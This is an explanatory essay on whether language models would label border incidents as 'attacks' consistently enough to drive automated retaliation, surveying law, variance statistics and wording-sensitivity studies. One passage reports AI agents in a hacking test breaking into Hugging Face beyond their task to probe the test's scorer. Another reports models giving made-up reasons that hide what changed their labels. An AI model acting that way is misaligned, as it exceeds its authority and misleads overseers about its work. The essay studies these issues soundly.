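# How stable are language models' judgments that an event was an "attack" or a "hostile act"?

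## Retaliation triggers written in words

A retaliation trigger is a rule that fixes in advance when one party will strike back at another. It contains a condition in ordinary language, such as "if B attacks A", and when an incident happens, a person or a machine has to decide whether the condition holds. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could read a report of the incident and return a verdict within seconds. Nobody appears to have published a study that directly tests whether current models would return the same verdict if the report were reworded, the countries' names were swapped or the question were asked again. The evidence has to come from related research on how people and machines classify reports of political violence, how they interpret legal texts, how country names affect models' answers, and how models behave in simulated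 crises.

### Threats, commitment and the second look

Suppose A can deter B from attacking only by threatening to retaliate. Retaliating would cost A money and get some of its people killed, and it might start a wider war. It would also come too late to prevent the attack. B can therefore expect that A won't retaliate after an attack, so the threat gives B little reason to hold off.

A committed agent is one way round the problem. It is an agent bound in advance to carry out a threat when the threat's condition holds, even if doing so then harms the agent. The binding might come from standing orders that nobody has the authority to cancel, or from software that its owner cannot stop. If B believes in the binding, B expects retaliation, and A may never have to retaliate at all. (How much deterrence A gets also depends on how reliably the retaliation follows real attacks and only real attacks,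 which a later section works out.)

The commitment that makes the threat believable also removes the chance to reconsider. A government without such a commitment can respond to a doubtful report by asking for better imagery, telephoning the other capital or waiting two days. It can even conclude that the event probably was an attack but that answering it is not worth a war. Because of these options, B would discount that government's threat. A committed agent has given them up, so the first label the incident gets, "attack" or "not an attack", determines whether the agent retaliates.

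International law requires a similar pause before a state uses force in self-defence. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of how states interpret the law on resorting to force, lists two limits that every state accepts. Even when facing an armed attack, a state may use force only where nothing milder would be effective, and only as much force as the situation requires. A procedure that goes straight from the label to retaliation skips both checks unless its trigger condition includes them.

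No government is known to use a language model in such a procedure. The closest public record is a list of US defence projects in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), compiled from contracts and announcements. It includes Thunderforge, a system for drafting and war-gaming military plans, and contracts from mid-2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The projects concern planning, intelligence summaries and targeting, though Drinkall only inferred that a couple of them involve a language model. These uses are close to decisions about force, but Thunderforge keeps a human in the loop, and no system on the list decides alone whether an attack has happened.

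### A drone and a radio relay

This section uses one invented example. A drone from B crosses into A and destroys an unstaffed radio relay, injuring nobody. B says it lost the control link. A has a committed agent whose trigger condition, the sentence that states when it must retaliate, is "if B attacks A". The trigger is the whole procedure that takes a report of the incident and returns "condition met" or "not met".

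Competent people could reasonably disagree about whether this borderline incident meets the condition. The law doesn't settle the matter, because lawyers and soldiers have produced several definitions of "attack" for different purposes.

The best-known trigger is in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not define the phrase. The usual guide is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on US support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from less grave ones by their "scale and effects". Schmitt and Pakkam report that the African Union's members have since defined both terms. Scale covers the duration, the targets, their locations and the weapons, while effects means the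 extent of the damage. The drone strike hit a single relay and caused no casualties, so it would probably not meet that standard. It looks much like the mere frontier incidents that the Court contrasted with armed attacks.

A lower threshold, "use of force", comes from Article 2(4) of the Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Every armed attack is a use of force, but on the prevailing view many uses of force fall short of an armed attack. B's drone could therefore break the law without giving A any right to respond with force. The United States rejects this gap and has long held that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, a position that Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier. Their survey covers cyber operations, where states and experts disagree about much else, but both thresholds are much older than the debate over how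 to apply them to cyber operations.

The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which tell American forces when they may use force, use a different vocabulary. They date from 1994 and, according to the law and security journal Just Security, were last updated in 2005. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes them as the backbone reference for US practice. In the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under freedom-of-information law, commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their units "in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". A pocket card for soldiers, which a veteran quotes in the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, defines a hostile act as "an actual use of force against you" and hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force against you". The card sets no minimum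 level of damage, and it extends self-defence to "mission essential equipment", which may well include a radio relay.

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of people in war, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The Office of the Judge Advocate General's *LOAC Handbook* (2025), a guide to the law of armed conflict for Canadian forces, likewise starts from "an act of violence against the enemy". Again, there is no minimum level of damage. But this definition is used to identify the operations in which a commander already at war must follow the rules on choosing targets, not to decide whether a country may go to war.

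B's story about the control link raises the question of intent for all of these. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on what it did, and that intention hardly matters. On this view, a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they disobey orders, and for the foreseeable results of deploying an autonomous system without adequate testing or supervision, so a lost link would be no excuse. But this is one scholar's reading, developed for AI in cyber operations, and governments have not fully accepted it. The United States includes "the intent of the actor" among the factors to weigh, while conceding that intent may be hard to discern, and Australia considers consequences that were "intended or reasonably expected".

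Applied to the relay, the definitions come apart roughly as follows. The entries are illustrations, and a good lawyer could contest several of them.

| Meaning of "attack" | If B ordered the strike | If B really lost the link |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack, prevailing view | Probably not: too small | Probably not: too small |
| Armed attack, US view | Yes | Disputed: same damage, no intent |
| Use of force | Probably yes | Disputed: same damage, no intent |
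| Hostile act | Yes, if the relay is essential equipment | Probably yes, on the card's wording |
| Hostile intent | Yes, while the drone is on its way | No, though A's troops could not have known |
| Attack under Article 49(1) | Yes, if A and B are already at war | Unclear: a malfunction may not be an "act" |

The sentence "if B attacks A" doesn't specify which of these rows is meant. Its writer may have had one in mind, but the agent committed to acting on it has only the wording to go by.

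### Whose act was it?

In a trigger such as "retaliate if B attacks", the word "B" can be as hard to apply as the word "attacks". In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been a sealed environment. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described their actions as unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which later joined the intrusion. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised Hugging Face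 as outside their assigned task. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* considers that US computer-crime law would ordinarily prohibit such conduct by a human, but that the case is difficult because no individual operator directed it. One can call the intrusion OpenAI's act, because OpenAI built and ran the agents, or call it an accident. The case doesn't resemble an armed attack between states and reveals little about where the threshold of violence lies. It does show that a capable system can do something elaborate and hostile-looking that its owner never ordered, which makes B's story about the control link harder to dismiss.

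The order in which the facts came out also matters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 as the work of an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to make decisions with legal consequences before it has the facts needed to classify the incident. Hugging Face could revise its view when those facts arrived, but an agent committed to retaliating that had acted on July 16 could not have taken its response back. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's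 model and predicts "an international crisis". His prediction is a guess in a blog post, but a plausible one, and it raises the possibility that the same conduct would be labelled differently depending on who was responsible.

### How a language model returns a label

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To use it as a classifier, an operator writes a prompt containing the trigger condition, the incident report and an instruction to answer "met" or "not met". The model computes a probability for each answer, and the software picks one. In the simplest set-up, the software passes only that answer to the rest of the trigger, which therefore treats a "met" with a probability of 51% the same as one with a probability of 99%.

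With just two possible answers, the formula is short:

P(met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the score for "met" minus the score for "not met", and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks among likely next words. In an invented example, if the report about the relay gives d = 0.2, the probability of "met" at a temperature of 1 is 55%, so about 55 of every 100 runs on the identical report would lead to retaliation. If an editor then changes a phrase and d drops to −0.2, the probability falls to 45%.

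As the temperature approaches 0, the software always takes the likelier answer. This largely removes the variation between repeated runs on one fixed report, but it magnifies the effect of changes in wording. The first version of the report yields "met" every time and the second version never does, so a shift of ten percentage points becomes a complete reversal.

In a clear case, the same slip of 0.4 would matter much less. If B's bombers had levelled a city, d might be 5, and the slip would lower the probability from 99.3% to 99.0%, too little for anyone to notice. On this simple picture, verdicts should be least stable for borderline incidents, where d is near zero. But many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which the picture leaves out, and a chance difference in the first few words of that reasoning can affect the verdict. A model's probabilities also need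 not be close to even when human opinion is evenly divided, so a model can give a probability near 0% or 100% for the drone incident.

### Wrong, vague and unstable labels

If the trigger returns "not met" after the bombing of the city, the label is wrong. The bombing is an attack under any sensible reading of the word, and one could show the trigger's designers their mistake.

No such demonstration is available for the drone. There the condition itself is vague, whoever or whatever has to apply it. Specialists have known about this problem for decades. *Internet Attacks*, a policy paper by Yurcik and Doss from the early 2000s, urged the United States to seek international definitions of "force" and "armed attack" for information warfare. In 2024 Schmitt and Pakkam still found "no consensus recipe" for assessing scale and effects. A better model would not remove this doubt, but wording the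 condition more precisely might reduce it.

A trigger is unstable if its label changes from "met" to "not met" when nothing relevant has changed, for example when someone writes "unmanned aircraft" instead of "drone" or moves the remark about the control link from the end of the report to the beginning. A model can be stable and still wrong. If it labeled every stray drone an attack, it would be perfectly consistent, but anyone who follows the *Nicaragua* judgment would consider it wrong every time. A model can also label a vague case consistently, but that is evidence only of how the model behaves and doesn't help establish whether the drone's action was an attack.

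Researchers can detect instability in a model's judgments without knowing the right answer, because "met" and "not met" cannot both be correct for the same facts under the same condition. They can therefore measure instability even for borderline incidents, where they cannot measure accuracy.

A label flip shows that a trigger is unstable only if the edit changed nothing relevant, and what counts as relevant depends on the meaning of "attack". Suppose the editor replaces "B says that it lost the control link" with "B says that it ordered the strike". If only physical effects matter, this edit is irrelevant and the label should not flip. But if hostile intent matters, the edit is highly relevant, and it would be worrying if the label stayed the same. An experimenter therefore has to choose a reading of "attack" before counting flips.

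## How unstable judgments are measured

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the report about the relay twice, with nothing changed, and compares the two labels. Let p be the probability that the model answers "met". The labels differ if the first run gives "met" and the second "not met", which happens with probability p(1 − p), or if the same two answers come in the opposite order, which is equally likely. So:

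disagreement between two runs = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.55, the figure used earlier for the relay, this is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Two runs would disagree about half the time, which is almost the highest rate possible with two labels. For the bombed city, where p was 0.993, they would disagree 1.4% of the time.

An experimenter who cannot get p directly from the model can estimate how often two runs disagree by running the model repeatedly. If k of R runs return "met", then k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 possible pairs of runs disagree. For example, if six of ten runs return "met", 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 53%.

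*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to a medical agent. The agent worked through 16 invented patient cases ten times each and made six yes-or-no decisions per case. Overall, 8.7% of the pairs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no written criteria. The condition "if B attacks A", on its own, also lacks criteria, but one medical decision is weak evidence that vagueness causes instability.

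### Changing one phrase

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a given change to the input changes the label. In the earlier example, an editor's change of phrase lowered p for the relay from 0.55 to 0.45. If the experimenter runs each version once, the two labels differ with probability

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

Two runs of the original report would have differed 49.5% of the time anyway. The edit cut the chance of retaliation by ten percentage points but raised the flip rate only one percentage point above that baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, the expected flip rate is the average run-to-run disagreement of the two versions plus the square of the change in p. Here the square is 0.1², or one percentage point. A flip rate no higher than the run-to-run disagreement is therefore poor evidence that an edit is harmless.

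The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, about 60% of them would go from "met" to "not met", whereas an edit with no effect would split them evenly. An experimenter could detect that imbalance with a few hundred incidents, each run once in each version. This test would not detect an effect if the edit pushed as many incidents towards "met" as away from it. Measuring the effect on the relay alone takes much more work. The experimenter would need roughly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop at the usual 5% significance level.

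The flip rate has a different weakness at a temperature of 0, where it counts a small change across the 50% line but misses a fall from 95% to 85%. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore favour comparing the model's probabilities directly.

### Neutral edits and small samples

Yang and colleagues also show how easily a flip rate can mislead, in this case by suggesting gender bias. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

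A paraphrase used like this is a neutral edit, a change that should not affect the label. Experimenters use it to measure how often labels change anyway. Suppose that replacing "B" with the name of a real rival flips 15% of a trigger's labels. That is weak evidence that the name matters unless the experimenter also knows how many labels flip when "drone" becomes "unmanned aircraft". The two edits should also be of similar size, since rewriting half a report will probably flip more labels than changing one word. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase each text until the share of changed words roughly matched that of the edit under test. When they rechecked an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical queries against such baselines, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The method can still detect real effects. It found a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations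 from their biographies.

Research on conflict has begun to use such baselines. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, compared neutral edits with loaded phrases in reports from West Africa. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, swapped the countries in a prompt and, as a baseline, reworded only its opening sentence. Neutral edits need to be written with some care. If "destroyed the relay" is changed to "knocked out the relay", a reader who thinks that the extent of the damage decides the matter could take the new phrase to mean that the relay is repairable. It would be sensible to have people check the edits first.

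Flip rates based on few cases are imprecise. Muki and Owolabi's highest flip rate, 66.7%, came from inserting "violating human rights" into reports from Cameroon. It is based on 4 flips in 6 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. With 40 flips in 60 independent cases, the rate would be the same but the interval would be roughly 53% to 78%. The six cases may not be independent, because Muki and Owolabi pooled the results of six models and may have shown the same report to each. Chance is also more likely to have inflated this rate because it was the highest among more than a dozen phrases.

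### Agreement across several prompts

A flip rate compares two versions of a prompt. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, a statistic devised for panels of human raters, and treat each version as a rater:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P, the observed agreement, is the share of pairs of versions that give an incident the same label, averaged over the incidents. Pₑ is the agreement expected if every version assigned labels at random in the overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

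Kappa needs several incidents, so this example groups the relay with the bombed city, a patrol that strays over the border and a fishing boat that drifts into A's waters. Three versions of the prompt all return "met" for the city and "not met" for the patrol and the boat. For the relay, two return "met" and one returns "not met". One of the relay's three pairs of labels agrees, so P = (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.83. Five of the twelve labels are "met", so Pₑ = (5/12)² + (7/12)² = 0.51. Kappa is then 0.66.

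*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used kappa this way for event coding, which sorts reports of political events into fixed categories. The prompt versions differed only in the order of the entries from the codebook, the written definitions and rules that coders must apply.

The same observed agreement can give different kappas. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), four models that checked software against design decisions also had an observed agreement of 0.83. They chose from three labels and their expected chance agreement was only 0.40, so kappa was 0.72. Kappa also depends on the mix of incidents. If the relay were placed among 19 incidents that every version labelled "not met", observed agreement would rise to 97%, but kappa would fall to 0.48, because versions that nearly always answer "not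 met" would agree by chance most of the time. Most incidents that a real trigger would be applied to are presumably not attacks, so a kappa from a balanced test set might not hold in actual use.

### Separating sampling from wording

Kappa doesn't reveal why the versions disagree. The wording may push the model one way or the other, or the runs may differ at random. To separate the two causes, count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. For one fixed wording, the variance of the label is p(1 − p), which is half the disagreement between two runs. Now let the wording vary too, so that p differs from one wording to the next, and call its mean π. Writing E for an average over wordings, the average variance within a wording is

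E[p(1 − p)] = π − E[p²]

and the variance of p between wordings is

Var(p) = E[p²] − π²

When these are added, E[p²] cancels and leaves π − π², the total variance of a label produced under a randomly chosen wording:

π(1 − π) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term on the right is the sampling part and the second is the wording part. Suppose half the possible wordings of the relay report give p = 0.1 and the other half give p = 0.7. The mean is 0.4, so the total is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The sampling part is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. Each p lies 0.3 from the mean, so the wording part is 0.3² = 0.09. Doubling the sampling part gives the disagreement rate for two runs on the same wording, 30%. Doubling the total gives the rate for two runs on independently chosen wordings, 48%.

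Statisticians call this identity the law of total variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies it to repeated answers to test questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third part for differences between test items. That part is desirable in a trigger, because a ruined city and a ruined relay should not be equally likely to be labelled an attack.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to explain why it matters to separate variance due to sampling from variance due to wording. Each model chooses answer A half the time overall. The first has a 50% chance of choosing A under every prompt, while the second always chooses A under half the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. Both have a total variance of 0.25, but it comes entirely from sampling in the first model and entirely from wording in the second.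 The second model would therefore look stable to an experimenter who reran one prompt a hundred times.

With few runs per wording, random noise can look like an effect of wording. Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of answering "met" under every wording, and the experimenter runs each wording twice. The observed shares of "met" will be 0, ½ or 1, and their variance will average 0.125 even though wording has no effect. Feng and colleagues use pairs of separate runs to estimate how much variance the noise adds, then subtract it. They checked this correction by treating identical prompts as if they were different, and it lowered the estimate for a Qwen model from 0.041 to about zero. In a comparison of a Qwen and a Gemma model, the correction reversed which one appeared more sensitive to wording.

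The corrected measure also showed an effect of temperature. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Qwen's sampling part fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but its wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. (With two labels, their terms are double those in the formula above.) The uncorrected wording figure did not change. These models were choosing the better of two answers, not classifying incidents, but the result fits the simple picture of a model's scores given earlier. As the temperature approaches 0, p approaches 0 for the relay wordings that had p = 0.1 and 1 for those that had p = 0.7. The variance is then 0.25, and all of it comes from wording.

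### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would begin with perhaps 60 short incident reports. Most would be borderline, like the one about the relay, and a few would be obvious attacks or accidents. Several lawyers, officers or trained coders would apply the trigger condition to each report without seeing one another's answers or the models'. Their disagreements would show which incidents really are borderline.

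The experimenter would then write ten neutral wordings of each report and place each in four contexts, with real or invented countries and with or without a written definition of "attack". They would run every combination ten times on each of five model versions at two temperatures, for a total of 240,000 runs. This is feasible, given that Feng and colleagues collected over a million judgments. The experimenter would also use a smaller set of reports with altered facts to check that the labels respond to changes that should matter.

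| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of an identical prompt | Sampling noise |
| Neutral wordings of one report | General sensitivity to wording, after subtracting sampling noise |
| Real against invented countries | The effect of who is involved, if it exceeds that of neutral edits |
| With and without a definition | How much of the instability comes from a vague condition |
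| Temperature 1 against 0 | Whether a lower temperature removes instability or shifts it into wording |
| One model version against the next | Whether an upgrade would change the verdict |
| "Lost the link" against "ordered the strike" | The weight the model gives to intent |
| Models' labels against human labels | Whether labels are least stable where people disagree |

Varying one factor at a time would take fewer runs but could miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a crossed design in which three AI judges rated 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. The combination of wording and judge accounted for another 12.4%, because the same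 rewording affected the judges differently. These percentages concern an average over many responses, where run-to-run noise largely cancels out, but the noise remains when a trigger acts on one verdict about one incident.

### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Some have a similar design but ask models what they would do, not whether an attack has occurred. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies the country that has to act and adds framing sentences. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) runs every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. In its scenario with balanced forces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the difference could arise even if the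 model described the enemy's conduct identically in both languages.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five older models to recommend a course of action in a crisis over a disputed territory. They drew 20 responses at a time and scored how much the texts differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency at temperature 0 than random sampling did. This is a reason to be careful about wording, but the study doesn't measure how often a label such as "attack" changes, because the recommendations were free text.

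Military benchmarks also don't measure this stability, for different reasons. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) gives 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on military doctrine and scores accuracy and refusals. Drinkall's test covers conduct during a war, not whether a state may resort to force. Experiments on legal interpretation and country-swap tests such as Poli-Bias each cover one part of the proposed design.

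Event coding comes closest to testing the label "attack" itself. A codebook for violence in Pakistan, reproduced in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), has an "attack on state" category for attacks by another country's armed forces on Pakistani territory that target the state or its representatives. The definition expressly includes strikes on Pakistani forces mistaken for militants, but it leaves open whether a drone that has lost its control link is "targeted" at anything. Coders who apply it must answer nearly the same question that a trigger depends on, but they classify events afterwards for a dataset and can correct a wrong label.

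## Changing the description of the incident

An editor could make the relay report sound worse by adding that the drone struck "brutally" or "unprovoked", or could open the report by crediting the account to A's state media. Muki and Owolabi made edits of these kinds to reports of real violence in Nigeria and Cameroon and counted how many labels changed. Their experiment seems to be the closest published test of whether the description alone changes the label, although the models were small and the categories were not "attack" and "not an attack".

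### Six categories of conflict event

The reports came from ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, whose coders write a short note on each event and assign it to one of six categories: violence against civilians, battles, explosions and remote violence, protests, riots, or strategic developments (such as arrests, looting and troop deployments). Muki and Owolabi gave the models these notes and treated ACLED's category as the correct answer. Their prompt listed the categories without ACLED's definitions, so the models had to use their own interpretation of "battle", just as a model applying "if B attacks A" has to use its own interpretation of "attack".

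Four of the models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2, are general-purpose and can be downloaded by anyone. They have between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they are cheap to run but much less capable than the leading commercial systems. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, were trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED. On 1,000 unedited reports per country, the general-purpose models matched ACLED's category 62% to 70% of the time in Cameroon and 65% to 79% in Nigeria, while the specially trained models matched it 94% to 97% of the time. All six ran without random sampling, so nearly all of the flips must come from the edits.

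Muki and Owolabi edited only reports that they had scored as unambiguous. Reports got this score mainly because the models agreed about them and were confident. The neutral edits changed a weekday, a number, a reporting verb such as "said" or a connective such as "later". The table pools the flip rates that Muki and Owolabi give for each of the four general models.

| Edit | Example | Cameroon | Nigeria |
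|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Monday" becomes "Tuesday" | 15.0% of 60 | 5.3% of 76 |
| Condemning phrase | Adds "unprovoked" | 24.4% of 160 | 25.7% of 152 |
| Excusing phrase | Adds "in self-defense" | 12.5% of 80 | 7.5% of 80 |
| Intensity word | Adds "brutally" | 21.9% of 96 | 10.1% of 168 |
| Different verb | "arrested" becomes "detained" | 20.2% of 84 | 9.0% of 144 |
| Source attribution | Adds "According to state media" | 17.5% of 240 | 8.3% of 228 |

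The table leaves out edits to place names and to the people involved, and edits that negated a verb. One of the negations turned "shot and killed" into "shot and did not kill", which changes the facts, so a flipped judgment there would not show that a model is unstable. Some of the neutral edits also change the facts. For example, changing "two" to "three" can add a death, and this may have raised the baseline slightly.

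### Which phrases had an effect

Only the condemning phrases in Nigeria flipped labels clearly more often than neutral edits did. Across all six models, "unprovoked" flipped 21.1% of labels in Nigeria and "using excessive force" flipped 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, the same phrases flipped 16.7% and 14.9%, but neutral edits flipped 12.2%, and neither difference was significant. Each phrase was tested on 114 cases in each country.

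Muki and Owolabi conclude that a phrase's effect on the label depends on the country. A simpler explanation that also fits their figures is that the models may have been less stable on the Cameroonian reports, whatever the edit. The condemning phrases flipped similar shares of labels in both countries, while neutral edits flipped almost three times as large a share in Cameroon.

The 66.7% flip rate for "violating human rights" in Cameroon is based on six cases, which appear to be one report given to six models. Each model received 40 condemning edits in Cameroon, the total expected if two phrases were each tried on 19 reports and two others were each tried on one. If so, four of the six models changed their label for that one report. The samples of 114 would likewise be 19 reports given to six models, so they carry less information than 114 separate reports would.

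Some verbs and intensity words also passed the usual 5% significance test. In Cameroon, "brutally" flipped 26.2% of 42 cases and "engaged" flipped three of six. In Nigeria, "executed" flipped 14.8% of 54. But Muki and Owolabi list 16 phrases for each country, and with that many tests, a few are likely to pass by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 16 leaves only "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" in Nigeria as significant.

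The evidence is even weaker for individual models. Only two of the 96 comparisons with neutral edits (eight kinds of edit, six models and two countries) were significant. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2% of OLMo's labels and 26.3% of Mistral's, compared with 5.3% and 0% for neutral edits. Each model received only 15 neutral edits in Cameroon and 19 in Nigeria, so all but large effects would have been hard to detect. In Cameroon, Llama changed its label more often after neutral edits (26.7%) than after condemning phrases (17.5%).

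The specially trained models were steadier. AfroConfliBERT never changed a label in Cameroon, and in Nigeria no kind of edit changed more than 7.9% of its labels. AfroConfliLLAMA changed some labels, but never significantly more often than after neutral edits. Muki and Owolabi also checked which piece of text most influenced AfroConfliBERT's label on each of 20 reports. In 12 it was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed", which is reassuring. In the other eight it was a punctuation mark, so some of the model's steadiness may come from having learned how ACLED formats its notes.

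### Errors that lean one way

A flip in this experiment is any change among the six categories, and many such changes would make no difference to a decision to retaliate, so it helps to know which categories the models confuse. Muki and Owolabi measured how often models confused battles with violence against civilians in unedited reports. In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles (18.29%) as violence against civilians, and Llama did so with 10.3% of battles. Neither model made the opposite error, which Gemma had 362 chances to make. Both models also leaned towards violence against civilians in Nigeria, where Gemma mislabelled 11.3% of battles this way and Llama 6.1%. Mistral and OLMo leaned the same way less strongly in Cameroon and hardly at all in Nigeria, while the specially trained models had no measurable lean in either country.

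Gemma's clean record on violence against civilians seems less impressive given how freely it applied that label in some other answers, since a model that overuses a label will seldom miss a case that deserves it. For example, when the government of Nigeria's Plateau State imposed a 24-hour curfew after an outbreak of violence, Gemma labelled the curfew itself as violence against civilians, while the other five models chose "strategic developments", as ACLED had.

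In another example, more relevant to retaliation, Cameroonian soldiers defused a bomb in the town of Kumba, and all four general models labelled the event as an explosion or remote violence. The report mentioned a bomb and an armed group, but nothing had exploded. These two reports come from a list of the events on which the models disagreed most, so they are not typical, but they show how violent vocabulary can lead models to label a nonviolent event as violent. Such a mistake could make a committed agent retaliate when there had been no attack.

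Either a battle or violence against civilians might satisfy "if B attacks A", so the 18.29% is not a rate of false retaliation. It would come close to one only for a narrower condition, such as "if B attacks A's civilians".

A common way to correct a model is to put worked examples in its prompt. Muki and Owolabi tried this on the Cameroonian reports, with three and then five examples of each category. The table gives the share of battles labelled as violence against civilians minus the share of violence against civilians labelled as battles, in percentage points. Zero means no bias toward either label.

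| Model | No examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18.3 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama | 10.3 | 1.5 | About 0 |
| Mistral | 3.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| OLMo | 2.5 | 1.6 | 10.4 |

Adding examples removed Llama's lean and gave Mistral one that it had barely shown before. OLMo was close to balanced with three examples per category and strongly unbalanced with five. An operator who tested OLMo with three and then added two more, expecting a small improvement, would have deployed a trigger that behaved differently from the one that passed the test.

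### The reasons the models gave

If a model gives reasons for its label, a person checking the trigger might be able to notice when a loaded word has changed the label. Muki and Owolabi tested this on Cameroonian reports whose labels had flipped. They ran the original and edited versions again, asking the model for three short observations: who acted, what they did and why the category fits. They then checked whether the stated reasons had changed and whether the model cited the edited words.

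The four general models produced 178 flips. Their stated reasons changed in 156 of these (88%), but cited the edit as the cause in only 22 (12%). That rate ranged from 8.3% for Mistral to 18.2% for Llama. In most cases, then, the new explanation supported the new label without indicating that the inserted phrase had influenced it.

Muki and Owolabi call this confabulation, meaning the model makes up a reason after the fact. Their prompt may have exaggerated the effect, because it limited each observation to 20 words and asked about actors, actions and categories, which left little room to mention an adverb. A prompt that asked directly which words mattered might have produced more accurate explanations. Still, an explanation in the format they used would be a poor safeguard against loaded wording.

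### Is "unprovoked" a fact?

Whether a label change caused by adding "unprovoked" is an error depends on how the label is defined. As Muki and Owolabi describe ACLED's rules, the distinction between a battle and violence against civilians depends on whether the non-state side is an organised armed group and whether the attackers deliberately targeted civilians. Who started the fighting doesn't matter, so adding "unprovoked" shouldn't change the label.

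In the condition "if B attacks A", the word "unprovoked" could matter a good deal. If A's troops had fired on B's forces an hour before the drone crossed the border, B could argue that it was defending itself, and A would have a weaker claim to be the victim of an armed attack. Calling the strike unprovoked denies that anything like this happened. If "attacks" refers to an armed attack, a model that ignored the word would therefore miss relevant information. Under Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, however, defensive violence is also an attack, so "unprovoked" is again irrelevant.

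Of the other phrases, "brutally" makes no difference under any of the definitions of "attack" set out earlier. "Violating human rights" suggests that the victims were defenceless, which matters for ACLED's distinction, so some of the flips it caused may have been reasonable inferences. "Using excessive force" implies that some force was justified.

In a real crisis, "unprovoked" is usually one side's claim. If A's defence ministry writes the incident report and the model accepts the word as fact, the ministry's wording has settled a disputed point. An experimenter could separate the word's tone from its content by stating in both versions of the report that no shots had been exchanged that week, and adding "unprovoked" to only one. Any extra flips would be hard to defend as a response to new information. Nobody seems to have run this test.

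### Larger models and loaded wording

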